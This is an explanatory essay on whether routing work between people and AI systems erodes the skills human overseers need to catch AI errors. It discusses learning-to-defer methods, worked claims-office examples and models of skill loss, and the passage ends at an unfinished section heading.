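# Does AI task allocation erode the human expertise needed to oversee AI?

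## What is the worry, and what must be true for it to hold?

Task allocation means deciding which person or AI system does each piece of work. An organisation that adopts an AI system will usually give it the work it does well and ask a person to check the results. That person is an overseer, whose job is to notice, correct or stop the system's errors. Many overseers built the skill they need for this by doing the work that the AI has taken over. The worry is that they will lose this skill, and that fewer people after them will acquire it.

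The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a lawyer who used to write contracts and now approves drafts from an AI system. It asks at what point, over two years of reviewing, the lawyer loses the feel for a strategic omission. A missing clause is harder to catch than a wrong figure on the page, because a reader notices it mainly by knowing what that kind of contract ought to contain. The lawyer learned this by drafting hundreds of contracts and still knows it during the first few months of reviewing. Unless the firm does something about it, nothing ensures that the reviewer will have this knowledge in year ten, or that the reviewer's successor will ever gain it.

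In work on medical training, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, define deskilling as the loss of skills a person already had, and never-skilling as the failure to develop essential skills. They add mis-skilling, in which an AI's mistakes reinforce wrong habits. Never-skilling is mostly a danger for beginners, though *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that expertise is uneven, so a senior clinician may meet a type of case for which they never built up the knowledge. Automation bias is a separate problem, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and it affects highly skilled people too.

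Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that standard, approval from someone who could not have spotted an error is not effective oversight. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that oversight arrangements tend to assume that overseers stay capable over time.

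### Bainbridge's argument

The argument is much older than today's AI. Bainbridge (1983) made it in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers, designers and regulators responded to the operators' mistakes by calling for systems without operators (Strauch, 2017, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*). Bainbridge thought this could not work, because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. People must then watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

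Taking over a process from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can move the process to a new operating level with a few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Fine control decays without use, so a veteran who has spent a long time only watching may handle the plant like a novice. People also take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

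Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge, which Bainbridge thought was just as easily lost. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. She expected people to retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

Watching is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can take over some of that burden, but they don't solve a further problem. The company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet the operator must now judge whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and it would remain one even if the operator's skills never faded. A lawyer in full practice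 would face the same difficulty in reviewing an AI that drafts better than any lawyer.

The people who monitored automated plants in her day had once run them by hand. She also reported some concern that the plants relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. An organisation in this position may look safe for decades. The law firm's present reviewers all used to draft, so their good results are weak evidence of how well reviewers who never drafted would do.

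Bainbridge's paper is an argument with fewer than four pages of text. She cites research on vigilance and on how novices and experts control a process, but she offers no measurements of operators losing skill over years of monitoring. Some of her concerns are also specific to the control room, where an emergency may leave seconds or minutes to act. She concluded that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", and a lawyer with an afternoon to check a draft can look things up. Her account of long-term knowledge applies better to the lawyer's work, since extra time is of limited use to a reader who does not know what to look for. Some AI systems may also bring back the time pressure. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement, produce plans and actions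 faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

### When software hands out the work

Bainbridge doubted the "Fitts list" approach to dividing labour, in which engineers assign to people and machines the tasks that each does best. She cited critics who found it insufficient, and one reason she gave was that it ignores how to support the operator's skills and motivation. Routing by past success automates this approach by having software send each kind of task to whichever human or AI has the best record on it.

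In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero apply her argument to AI agents that allocate work. They propose a framework in which an agent breaks a goal into parts, matches each part to a capable worker, human or machine, and hands over authority and responsibility along with the task. They warn that such delegation, though efficient, may gradually erode people's skills until they can no longer perform certain tasks or judge them accurately. They think this is especially likely if the division of tasks between people and AI is systematically biased.

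To see why the bias matters, suppose an office handles 1,000 contracts a year, 100 each of ten kinds, and an AI system takes half. If the software assigns contracts at random, the lawyers still write about 50 of every kind. If it instead gives the AI the five kinds on which the AI has the better record, the lawyers write 100 of each remaining kind and none of the AI's five. Their workload is the same either way, but when the software routes by record, they get no practice in the kinds of contracts where their job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

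Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to take the routine work, which is low in complexity and subjectivity. People will step in for odd cases and critical failures, still accountable for the outcome but without the situational awareness that routine work used to give them. Many juniors also learn their trade through routine tasks, so the same allocation threatens what they call the apprenticeship pipeline. Tomašev and colleagues infer all this from Bainbridge and give no measurements of their own. They suggest that an allocator should occasionally send people work it would otherwise give to an AI.

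The worry can arise even when AI does not take over a whole job. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents enter 2,078 job tasks. Erosion of workers' capabilities made up 21.3% of the scenarios, mostly in cases where the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one. When 45 workers rated a sample from their own occupations, the average plausibility rating was 4.03 out of 5. This is evidence that the worry makes sense to people who know the jobs, but almost all of the scenarios are hypothetical, so the study does not measure how often the harm occurs.

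### Not seeing and not looking

A client can end up with the same bad contract for very different reasons. One lawyer may read the draft carefully and not notice that a clause is missing, while another, who would have spotted the gap in a minute, may sign without reading.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. These conditions distinguish the two lawyers. The careful lawyer lacks knowledge, while the one who signs without reading has the knowledge but falls short on self-control or intention. Sterz and colleagues treat boredom as a failure of self-control, giving the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles and cannot keep their mind from wandering. Deskilling and never-skilling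 leave overseers unable to recognise errors, whereas automation bias leads them not to check for errors they could recognise. More practice at drafting would help the careful lawyer but might do nothing for the other, who may need fewer drafts to approve or a better reason to read them.

Studies of missed errors do not always separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to check. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator research in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% in scenarios where they could have checked the information that would have exposed the machine's mistake, but apparently didn't. Abdulnour and colleagues mention a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. That figure alone is equally consistent with students not knowing the medicine and with their trusting the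 model too much. Researchers can tell these apart by also measuring how well people do the task without AI. A student who solves the case alone but gets it wrong with the AI had the knowledge and did not use it.

An overseer with the knowledge and the will to check AI output can still fail because there is too much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI systems doing AI research may produce more than human reviewers can check long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. These failures probably worsen one another, because an overseer who stops checking also stops practising, and one who has lost the skill gains little from checking. Mitchell and colleagues do not separate them when they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". That may well be right about a tired reviewer, but it is less helpful to an employer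 who has to choose between training and shorter shifts.

### The argument in four links

The worry about task allocation is chiefly about the overseer who can no longer see the error. For it to hold, four things must be true:

1. Routing work by past success narrows the range of tasks that people practise.
2. Narrower practice lowers people's skill at the tasks they have given up, or keeps newcomers from acquiring it.
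3. Overseers with less skill miss more of the AI's errors.
4. Nothing else catches the errors that they miss.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Routing tasks to AI might leave people's practice as broad as before if they move on to new kinds of work. It might even leave them with work that demands more expertise. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an analysis by Autor and Thompson in which automation's effect on the expertise a job demands depends on whether it takes over the job's most or least expert tasks.

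People might also practice fewer kinds of tasks without losing much skill, since some skills last longer without practice than others. Airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation, for instance, retain manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. Or people might lose skill without missing more errors, because judging work can take less skill than producing it, as when someone who cannot cook can tell that a soup is too salty.

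Finally, other checks may catch errors that a reviewer misses. Tomašev and colleagues note that software can check a mathematical proof automatically, while open-ended research needs trusted workers or expensive expert review. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of human oversight, in which someone reads each output as it comes, developers watch for patterns across many outputs, and compliance officers enforce the rules.

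The argument requires all four statements to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each statement an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 40% chance. Each statement can also be true to a greater or lesser degree. Even if all four were true, a slight loss of skill would be a small problem if a backstop caught most errors.

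Sceptics have three main replies. Some say that the lost skills are no longer needed. Samir Grover, in the newsletter *samirgrovermd*, calls it inefficient to insist that doctors do a task manually when a safe, regulated, automated alternative exists. He asks which skills doctors can let go and which they must keep at a baseline for safety. Others say that AI can do the checking, or will become reliable enough to need little of it. Still others say that good design prevents the loss, through tools that make errors easier to see or practice that employers build into the job. This last reply concedes the most, because it assumes that skills would otherwise be lost. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough, because an explanation of what an AI did is useful only to the extent that the reader can still judge it.

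## How does routing by past success work, and does it narrow what people practise?

Routing by past success needs a rule for comparing a person with an AI on each piece of work. Researchers have worked out such rules in detail for learning to defer, a machine-learning method that trains a system to decide which cases to answer and which to hand to a person. The method is designed for accuracy, and any change in what the person practises is a side effect.

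### How a system learns to hand over a case

An older method, rejection learning, lets a model decline a case when its confidence is low, at a fixed penalty for each refusal. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that the method should also account for who gets the case next. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but often misses the unpigmented kind. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed penalty with the doctor's expected error on the case, and called the result learning to defer.

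Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method the form that much later work builds on. Their system has a classifier, which proposes an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert. Training requires past cases with the correct answer and the answer the expert gave. The best possible rule is then simple. The system should hand over a case when

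P(person is right | case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | case).

Sending each case to whichever of the person or the model is more likely to be right gives the fewest errors overall, because it minimizes the chance of an error on each case. If asking the person takes time or money, the designer can account for that by choosing the person only when their chance of being right exceeds the model's by some margin.

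A neural network can't learn the rule directly from a count of errors, because training improves a network in small steps, while the count changes in jumps and so gives no direction for the next step. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "hand over" to the network's list of possible labels. Training raises the score of the correct label on every case, and also raises the score of handing over if the expert got that case right. They prove that a network that minimises this training objective follows the optimal rule. For example, if the most likely label has a 60% chance of being correct and the expert has a 75% chance, such a network would score the label at about 0.34 and handing over at about 0.43, so the expert would get the case.

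The rule compares how likely the AI and the person are to be right today. It leaves out what the person did last month and what they may need to know next year. Madras and colleagues model the human decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box".

### A claims office with four kinds of work

Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims a month of each of four kinds, and both a claims handler and an AI system can decide them. The insurer sends each kind to whichever has the better record on it.

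| Kind of claim | AI right | Handler right | Who gets it | Handler's monthly cases, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 90% | 85% | AI | 100 → 0 |
| Motor | 85% | 84% | AI | 100 → 0 |
| Home | 80% | 78% | AI | 100 → 0 |
| Liability | 60% | 75% | Handler | 100 → 100 |
| All four | 78.75% | 80.5% | Together: 82.5% | 400 → 100 |

Routing raises accuracy from the handler's 80.5% to 82.5%, or eight more correct decisions out of 400. The handler is more accurate than the AI overall but receives just one of the four kinds of claim, which makes up a quarter of the work.

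The rule routes cases to whoever is ahead, however small the lead. On motor claims, if the AI leads by one point, the handler loses 100 cases of practice a month in exchange for one more correct decision. A lead that small is also hard to measure. If the AI and the handler each decided 100 separate motor claims, chance alone would typically shift the gap between their records by about five points. Even if the handler were truly a point better, the AI would come out ahead nearly four times in ten. It would take roughly 10,000 claims each to establish a one-point gap with ordinary statistical confidence.

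Learning to defer can be finer-grained than this, because it scores each case separately. Suppose that 20 of the 100 travel claims are unusual, and that the AI gets 60% of those right while the handler gets 75%. A system that can identify those 20 in advance will send them to the handler and leave the other 80 to the AI. The handler then sees only unusual travel claims, without the ordinary ones that help them recognise what is unusual. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar from AI agents that delegate work. Practice can therefore narrow within a kind of work as well as between kinds.

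Training can make the two records differ more. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier together with the rejector, which decides which cases go to the expert, so a classifier with limited capacity can be less accurate on the cases that the expert handles well. In their illustration, a simple classifier cannot fit two groups of cases at once, and the expert is perfect on the larger group. The best combined system fits the classifier to the smaller group and sends the larger one to the expert. An AI trained this way gets better at cases the person handles badly, but its accuracy may fall on cases the person handles well.

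Some organisations might reserve a share of the work for people. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) study this case in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, using the example of a hospital that gives 90% of tasks to a model and 10% to a human expert. They show that the best policy subtracts a constant from each agent's expected accuracy, reflecting how scarce that agent's time is, and sends the task to whoever has the highest result. Such a quota guarantees the person a certain amount of work, but not a variety of it. In the claims office, liability claims alone would fill a 25% quota. At 50%, the handler would get motor claims back, because the AI's lead is smallest there, and travel claims would come back last.

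### What the system stops seeing

A router gets feedback on someone's performance only from the cases it sends them, which is called selective feedback. During training it may have the handler's answers on every kind of claim. Once it is running, each claim gets one answer, which updates only the record of whoever gave it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its method. When the system defers to an expert, it receives feedback on whether that expert was right, but not on how anyone else would have done.

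The handler's motor record therefore stays at 84% after their last motor claim. Suppose that after two years without practice the handler's true accuracy has fallen to 70%. The record doesn't change, and the office's results don't suffer, because the AI was already deciding those claims. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that, in general, tracking a person's changing accuracy improves routing only if the person moves from below the AI's level to above it, or the reverse. Both 84% and 70% are below the AI's 85%, so detecting the fall would not make routing more accurate. Knowing about the fall would still be very useful to the insurer if it relies on the same handler to catch the 15 motor claims in every 100 that the AI gets wrong.

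An outdated record can also lead the router to assign claims wrongly. Suppose fraudsters change their methods and the AI's accuracy on motor claims drops to 75%. The system compares this with the handler's old 84% and returns the claims to the handler, who now gets only 70% right. It can also make the opposite error and withhold claims from a handler who has retrained and would now get 90% right. The handler has no way to show this improvement because a system that rarely defers, as Mou and colleagues put it, "cannot notice when the expert recovers".

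The AI's own record may be unreliable as well. Wu and colleagues assume that the correct answer becomes known after each prediction, though it may arrive late. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, but in a claims office the overseer's review may be the only check on a decision. Every mistake the overseer missed would then count as a success in the record, so the AI would appear to improve as the overseer's skill faded.

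### Exploration measures skill but gives little practice

The usual remedy for selective feedback is exploration, which means sometimes trying options that look worse in order to learn about them. It comes from bandit algorithms, which are named after slot machines. A gambler choosing among machines with unknown payouts should sometimes play one that has paid less, because its low payouts so far may just be bad luck.

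Dang and colleagues' system usually takes the option that looks best, but with some small probability it picks at random from all the options. If the claims office did this with two options, the AI and the handler, an exploration rate of 5% would give the handler two or three motor claims a month. Wu and colleagues test Thompson sampling, in which the system draws a plausible accuracy for each agent from the evidence so far and gives the task to the agent with the highest draw. An agent with a short record has a wide range of plausible values, so it gets some tasks that it would not get on its average alone.

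Either approach could correct a record that was unlucky or out of date. The correction might be slow, since the handler would need more than three years to decide 100 motor claims at two or three a month. But the system would have some chance of detecting that 84% had fallen to 70%.

Two or three claims a month give a handler much less practice than 100, and the algorithm is unlikely to send more. Each exploratory case is expected to have a worse outcome, so a good algorithm explores as little as it can. Dang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average gap between their method and the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, which can happen only if clearly worse choices make up a shrinking share of the total. Once the evidence shows that the handler is worse at motor claims, the algorithm sends the handler almost none. But a handler who must decide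 ten motor claims a month to stay competent still needs them in the fifth year, even when nobody doubts that the AI is better.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) assumes that asking for an expert's answer changes neither the answer nor the outcome, just as a forecast does not affect the weather. This makes sense for many experts but fits a learner badly. The paper also compares its algorithm with an ideal one that makes the best choice in each case. This comparison does not count the benefit of asking someone a question now so that they can answer a harder one next year.

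### Routing to people whose accuracy changes

Research on learning to defer has mostly treated human accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues keep the optimal rule but use the person's chance of being right at that moment, mainly to account for fatigue and lapses of attention. Among 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images, they found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of the session. They built simulated experts from three of these workers. A system that used the expert's recent results was between 0.9 and 3.3 points more accurate than one that ignored time. They also simulated a radiologist who tires over each working day and recovers less towards the end of the week, deliberately exaggerating the swings.

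One of their simulations represents learning through practice by making an expert better at spotting hate speech as the sequence of posts advances. The improvement depends only on position in the sequence, so the expert improves at the same rate whether the system sends them every post or none.

In the fatigue-aware method that Mou and colleagues cite, the person's accuracy does depend on routing. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts the cases the person takes. The count stays the same when the AI takes a case. As it grows, the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls, peaking after 5 to 20 cases in the paper's 200-image sessions. The system has to plan ahead because each case it sends to the person changes how well they will do on the next. On a test with 100 categories of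 image, it scored 74.0 on a measure that averages accuracy over different divisions of the work, against 71.0 for the best competing method.

This model suits changes in performance within a single working session. Zhang and colleagues compare their curves with a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. But the counter combines all kinds of cases and resets at the start of each session to represent a night's sleep, so the model cannot represent a handler who has not seen a motor claim for a year. After the warm-up, every case the system withholds leaves the person fresher. Dang and colleagues also allow an expert's reliability to drift, but they fix the course of the drift in advance, so routing cannot cause it.

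None of these methods models a person as having a separate skill for each kind of work that grows with practice and fades without it. Some models from outside the learning-to-defer literature, such as those in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) and *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026), do make a worker's later skill depend on how much of the work they do themselves. A router that leaves out this dependence cannot weigh current accuracy against workers' later skill, however well it estimates current accuracy.

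### Fewer kinds of work, more practice at each

Narrower practice might still be better practice. In the claims office, the handler's workload falls to 100 cases only because nothing replaces the claims that go to the AI. An insurer with four such handlers and four times as many claims could give all 400 monthly liability claims to one handler, who would be as busy as before and get four times as much practice at liability. If that handler's accuracy on those claims rose from 75% to 85%, the whole office's accuracy would rise from 82.5% to 85%, a larger gain than the original routing produced.

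Bandit research has a formal counterpart to this argument. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) studies options whose reward rises each time the algorithm chooses them, with diminishing returns. Spreading choices evenly can leave every option with too little use to become good, but it is hard to tell early which option is worth developing. In the worst case, even the best algorithm falls further behind the best single option as the number of options grows. Routing by past success has the same difficulty, because a record shows only who is better now, and a novice might have overtaken the AI with another 200 cases.

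Specialisation may therefore be good for the insurer's output, but it does much less for oversight. In the office with four handlers, the AI decides 1,200 claims a month and gets 180 of them wrong, all in travel, motor and home. The remaining handler is becoming an expert in liability, the one kind of claim the AI does not decide. That expertise helps with the 180 errors only as far as it carries over to other kinds of claim. Wu and colleagues cite research in which clinicians do well on familiar types of case but do not generalise equally well to all types, which suggests that the carry-over is partial. Field studies of call centres and similar workplaces offer more direct evidence on specialisation and variety. The other three handlers no longer decide any claims, so their breadth depends on what other work the insurer gives them.

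### How far workplaces use such routing

Simple forms of this routing were in use by 2020. That year, Mozannar and Sontag cited content moderation on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filtered out the inappropriate posts that were easy to detect and human moderators screened the rest. Such a filter needs only a measure of the algorithm's confidence, not a record of what each moderator is good at.

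Simple rules can narrow practice as much as sophisticated ones. If a manager at the insurer used a spreadsheet to assign the AI every kind of claim it got right at least 80% of the time, the AI would get travel, motor and home claims, the same as before.

There is much less evidence of workplaces using the full method, in which software learns each person's strengths and routes work accordingly. The experiments on human experts described here used simulated people or people's previously recorded answers, so the routing never changed what anyone practised. Mou and colleagues say their system needs validation with real clinicians or moderators before any high-stakes use. They also warn that a system that takes cases from an expert it rates as unreliable can reduce human oversight when the system itself is wrong.

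The claims office arithmetic shows that routing by past success will narrow what people practise wherever the AI has the better record on some kinds of work and nothing else sends those cases back to people. These experiments cannot show how often that happens to real employees. Many people may lose practice without any routing software because their job changes from writing to reviewing, as the contract lawyer's did. *Managing the Human Fallback* gives the example of the Linux kernel, where a person reviews AI-written code and is responsible for it.

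## What do models predict when skill depends on use?

Several 2026 papers model how practice affects later skill, which routing methods leave out. In these models, people learn by doing the work and forget when an AI does it, and the AI's share of the work can change as their skill changes.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, consider a learner who faces many similar tasks, does some alone and delegates the rest. Two numbers describe the learner: skill, s, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks delegated, p. The AI has a fixed skill, a. The learner's two numbers change over time as follows:

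change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the skill equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks the learner does alone and with how much the learner still has to learn. The term Δps represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with the learner's current skill. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning.

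In the delegation equation, (1 − s)² is the penalty for the learner's errors and (1 − a)² is the penalty for the AI's. Delegation rises when the AI does better work than the learner and falls when the learner does better, at a speed set by κ. The factors outside the brackets keep both numbers between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose these factors for mathematical reasons and do not present them as a finding about how people learn.

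### Fixed and adaptive delegation

Suppose Δ is 2, so that at skill 0.5 a delegated task removes twice as much skill as a task done alone adds. If an employer fixes the share delegated, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp).

A learner who always delegates half the tasks ends up with a skill of 0.33, and one who always delegates a fifth ends up with 0.67. Beginners and experts who delegate the same share reach the same level. Delegating a fixed share of tasks lowers the skill people end up with, but they lose all of it only if they delegate everything.

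When learners delegate based on how well they perform compared with the AI, almost all of them end up either with full skill and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything. Both outcomes sustain themselves because learners who are better than the AI take work back and get more practice, while those who are worse hand over more work and get less.

Between the extremes lies a saddle point, a balance that the slightest disturbance can upset. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the saddle point is at skill 0.5 and delegation 0.33. Delegation stays constant there because the learner and the AI do equally good work, and skill stays constant because learning and forgetting cancel out at that level of delegation. A boundary through this point separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. It slopes upwards because a more skilled learner can delegate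 more and still recover, whereas a beginner may lose all skill after modest delegation.

If the AI's skill is 0.9, the saddle point moves to skill 0.9 and delegation 0.05. A learner at that level has little left to learn and a lot to forget, so doing 95% of the tasks alone only just maintains the skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI shifts the whole boundary downwards, so more starting points end in skill loss. This happens because delegation rises whenever the AI is more skilled than the learner, which is true of more learners when the AI is better.

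Suppose a learner has a skill of 0.6 and delegates 30% of tasks to an AI. If that share stayed fixed, the learner's skill would settle at 0.54, regardless of the AI's skill. If delegation instead depends on performance and the AI's skill is 0.5, the learner outperforms the AI, takes back tasks and eventually reaches full skill. If the AI's skill is 0.9, the same learner eventually loses all skill.

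Routing by past success resembles this model with a very high κ. Huang and Vishnoi show that faster adjustment lowers the boundary for people who are behind the AI and raises it for people who are ahead. The outcome then depends less on how much someone delegates at first and more on whether they start ahead of the AI. The insurer in the earlier example switched all its motor claims at once, so a handler one point behind the AI would lose all practice on them and, in this model, eventually all skill.

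In the model, delegation responds to the learner's current skill, but a real router cannot observe that skill once it has stopped sending that person work.

### Why less skill can mean more output

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that learners who start below the AI's level and delegate some of their work eventually perform worse than they would have without AI, even if the AI helped at first. The proof relies on the assumption that practice alone takes everyone to perfect performance, which the AI never reaches.

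The learner with a skill of 0.6 starts with an error penalty of 0.16 when working alone. With the better AI, the learner ends up delegating everything, at a penalty of 0.01. This is a long-run loss only because solo practice would have reduced the penalty to zero. If solo practice could raise skill only to 0.8, where the penalty is 0.04, delegating everything would permanently improve the work.

So better AI leads more people to the low-skill outcome, but they lose less output as a result. Their own skill still falls to zero. The model includes no further harm from that loss, because nobody in it reviews the AI's work.

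Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, look at output more closely. In their model a decision-maker chooses how intensively a worker uses AI, u, knowing that this will erode the worker's skill, S. The worker's output is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u.

The first part is what the worker contributes without AI. In the second part, α is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, and β measures how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. γ makes each further increase in AI use less productive, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. Skill moves towards the worker's full potential multiplied by 1 − u, so someone who uses AI for half their work eventually has half their potential skill.

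The table shows four cases calculated from these equations with the paper's illustrative values: potential, β and γ all equal 1, the rate of learning and forgetting is 0.3 a year, and the decision-maker discounts the future at 10% a year.

| What the AI adds (α) | AI use chosen | Long-run skill | Output at adoption | Long-run output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 12.5% | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
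| 1.5 | 37.5% | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.05 |
| 3.0 | 100% | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

When α is 1.0, output jumps by 11% and stays above its old level for about seven years before settling 2% below it. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. A decision-maker who foresees this loss may still accept it because the gains come first. When α is 1.5, the worker loses more than a third of their skill, but output still ends 5% higher. When α is 3.0, the worker loses all their skill and output doubles. Combined output depends on both how much the AI adds and how much skill the worker loses.

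Good output is therefore poor evidence that people have kept their skill. Output rises at first in every case where someone adopts the AI, so a firm cannot tell from early figures which case it is in. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends this point from single workers to whole firms, where no individual's output would show that a cohort had stopped learning.

### Who chooses, and who gains most from AI

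Caosun and Aral use "augmentation trap" only for cases where AI leaves the worker worse off over a whole career, by the worker's own estimation, so a steady-state loss alone does not qualify. In their model, workers who choose their own AI use and care only about output cannot end up worse off in this way, because they could always have chosen to use none. The trap requires a conflict of interest between the worker and the manager or firm. A manager who expects to stay three years may value skill less than a worker planning a ten-year career, or the worker may value skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to change employers. In one example, the manager sets AI use at 26% where the worker would have chosen 14%, and the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86.

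Huang and Vishnoi's model produces skill loss without such a conflict, because their learner delegates based on current performance, without considering the effect on later skill. An employer could help such a learner by explaining the risk of skill loss, but that wouldn't change the decisions of a manager who already knows about it and expects to leave before it matters.

Foresight does not always prevent the split into two extremes, either. Caosun and Aral find this split when AI substitutes for skill so strongly that weaker workers gain more from using it. These workers use AI more, lose skill and then have even more reason to use it. In their example, workers have a potential of 5. Those whose skill starts below about 1.67 end with none, while those who start above that level reach their full potential.

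If AI instead helps skilled workers more, they use it heavily, lose some skill and then cut back, so workers with the same potential end up equally skilled. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a tool is more useful to people who know the work or to people who don't. In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, the AI's work is equally good whoever delegates it, so weaker learners always have more to gain from using it.

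### Output can fall without any loss of skill

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to make. Their productivity depends on effort plus a joint contribution from skill and AI assistance, and effort lowers their utility. If skill is fixed, better AI replaces some effort, but productivity still rises. The paper then shows two separate ways productivity can fall.

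One way better AI can lower average output is by reducing the number of workers who become skilled. Suppose that 60% of workers are skilled and produce 20 units each, while the rest produce 10. Better AI raises the skilled workers' output to 21, but the unskilled workers put in less effort, so their output stays at 10. Average output rises from 16 to 16.6. But workers build skill through effort, so over time fewer of them become skilled. If the skilled share drops to 40%, average output falls to 14.4, even though skilled workers still produce 21 units each and unskilled workers still produce 10.

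The other way involves no change in skill. If an AI sometimes fails, workers may still put in less effort because they expect it to work, like the lawyer who signs a draft without reading it. When the AI becomes more capable but no more reliable, they cut their effort further. Average productivity then falls if the output lost when the AI fails exceeds what the AI adds when it works. An employer whose results worsen after an AI upgrade therefore can't conclude that the staff have lost their skills, because they may just be trying less hard.

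Aouad and colleagues report that most of their findings hold when workers look ahead. In their model, workers can also split into separate groups by skill when both mechanisms operate and people differ in how well they handle unreliable AI output.

### Whether people can go back

An organisation that regrets adopting AI might want to return to human work. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which people tend to copy peers who are doing better. The value of a person's work without AI equals their skill, while work with AI has the same value whoever does it. Skill grows towards a maximum of 1 while people work without AI and fades towards 0 while they use it.

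In the paper's model, a population of experts adopts AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. If skills never faded, the population would return to human work as soon as the AI's value dropped below 1. With fading skills, it returns only if the value drops below 0.32, under the paper's default settings. The threshold is lower because someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, and may well go back to using AI before relearning enough for others to want to copy them. Between 0.32 and 1, a population tends to keep working the way it already does.

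The speed at which people forget doesn't affect either threshold, but doubling the speed at which they relearn raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49. Faster forgetting does make a mixed population tip into full reliance more easily. When AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, the tipping point is 71% of people using AI if skills fade half as fast as people relearn them, and 48% if they fade twice as fast.

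A temporary advantage for AI can be enough to lock a population into relying on it. In a version of the model where people occasionally try the other way of working at random, Lambiotte temporarily doubled the AI's value from 0.6 to 1.2. Every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI when the increase lasted 15 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their AI use about once a week, the critical period is roughly four months. The locked-in population then does work worth 0.6, down from nearly 1, so in this case lower skill does mean lower output.

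Populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill could end at opposite extremes, depending on who held the skill. In one set of simulations, skill held by someone still working without AI influenced the outcome about three times as much as the same amount held by an AI user, whose skill was still fading. An employer who wants to be able to go back to working without AI may do better with a few people in full practice than with a larger number of former experts.

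These results depend on people copying others' choices based on what those others earn now, without considering what they themselves would earn after switching. Lambiotte also considers the case where AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, because it becomes too similar. If this effect is strong enough, the population settles into a stable mix of people who use AI and people who don't, instead of reaching either extreme.

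### Changing the assumptions

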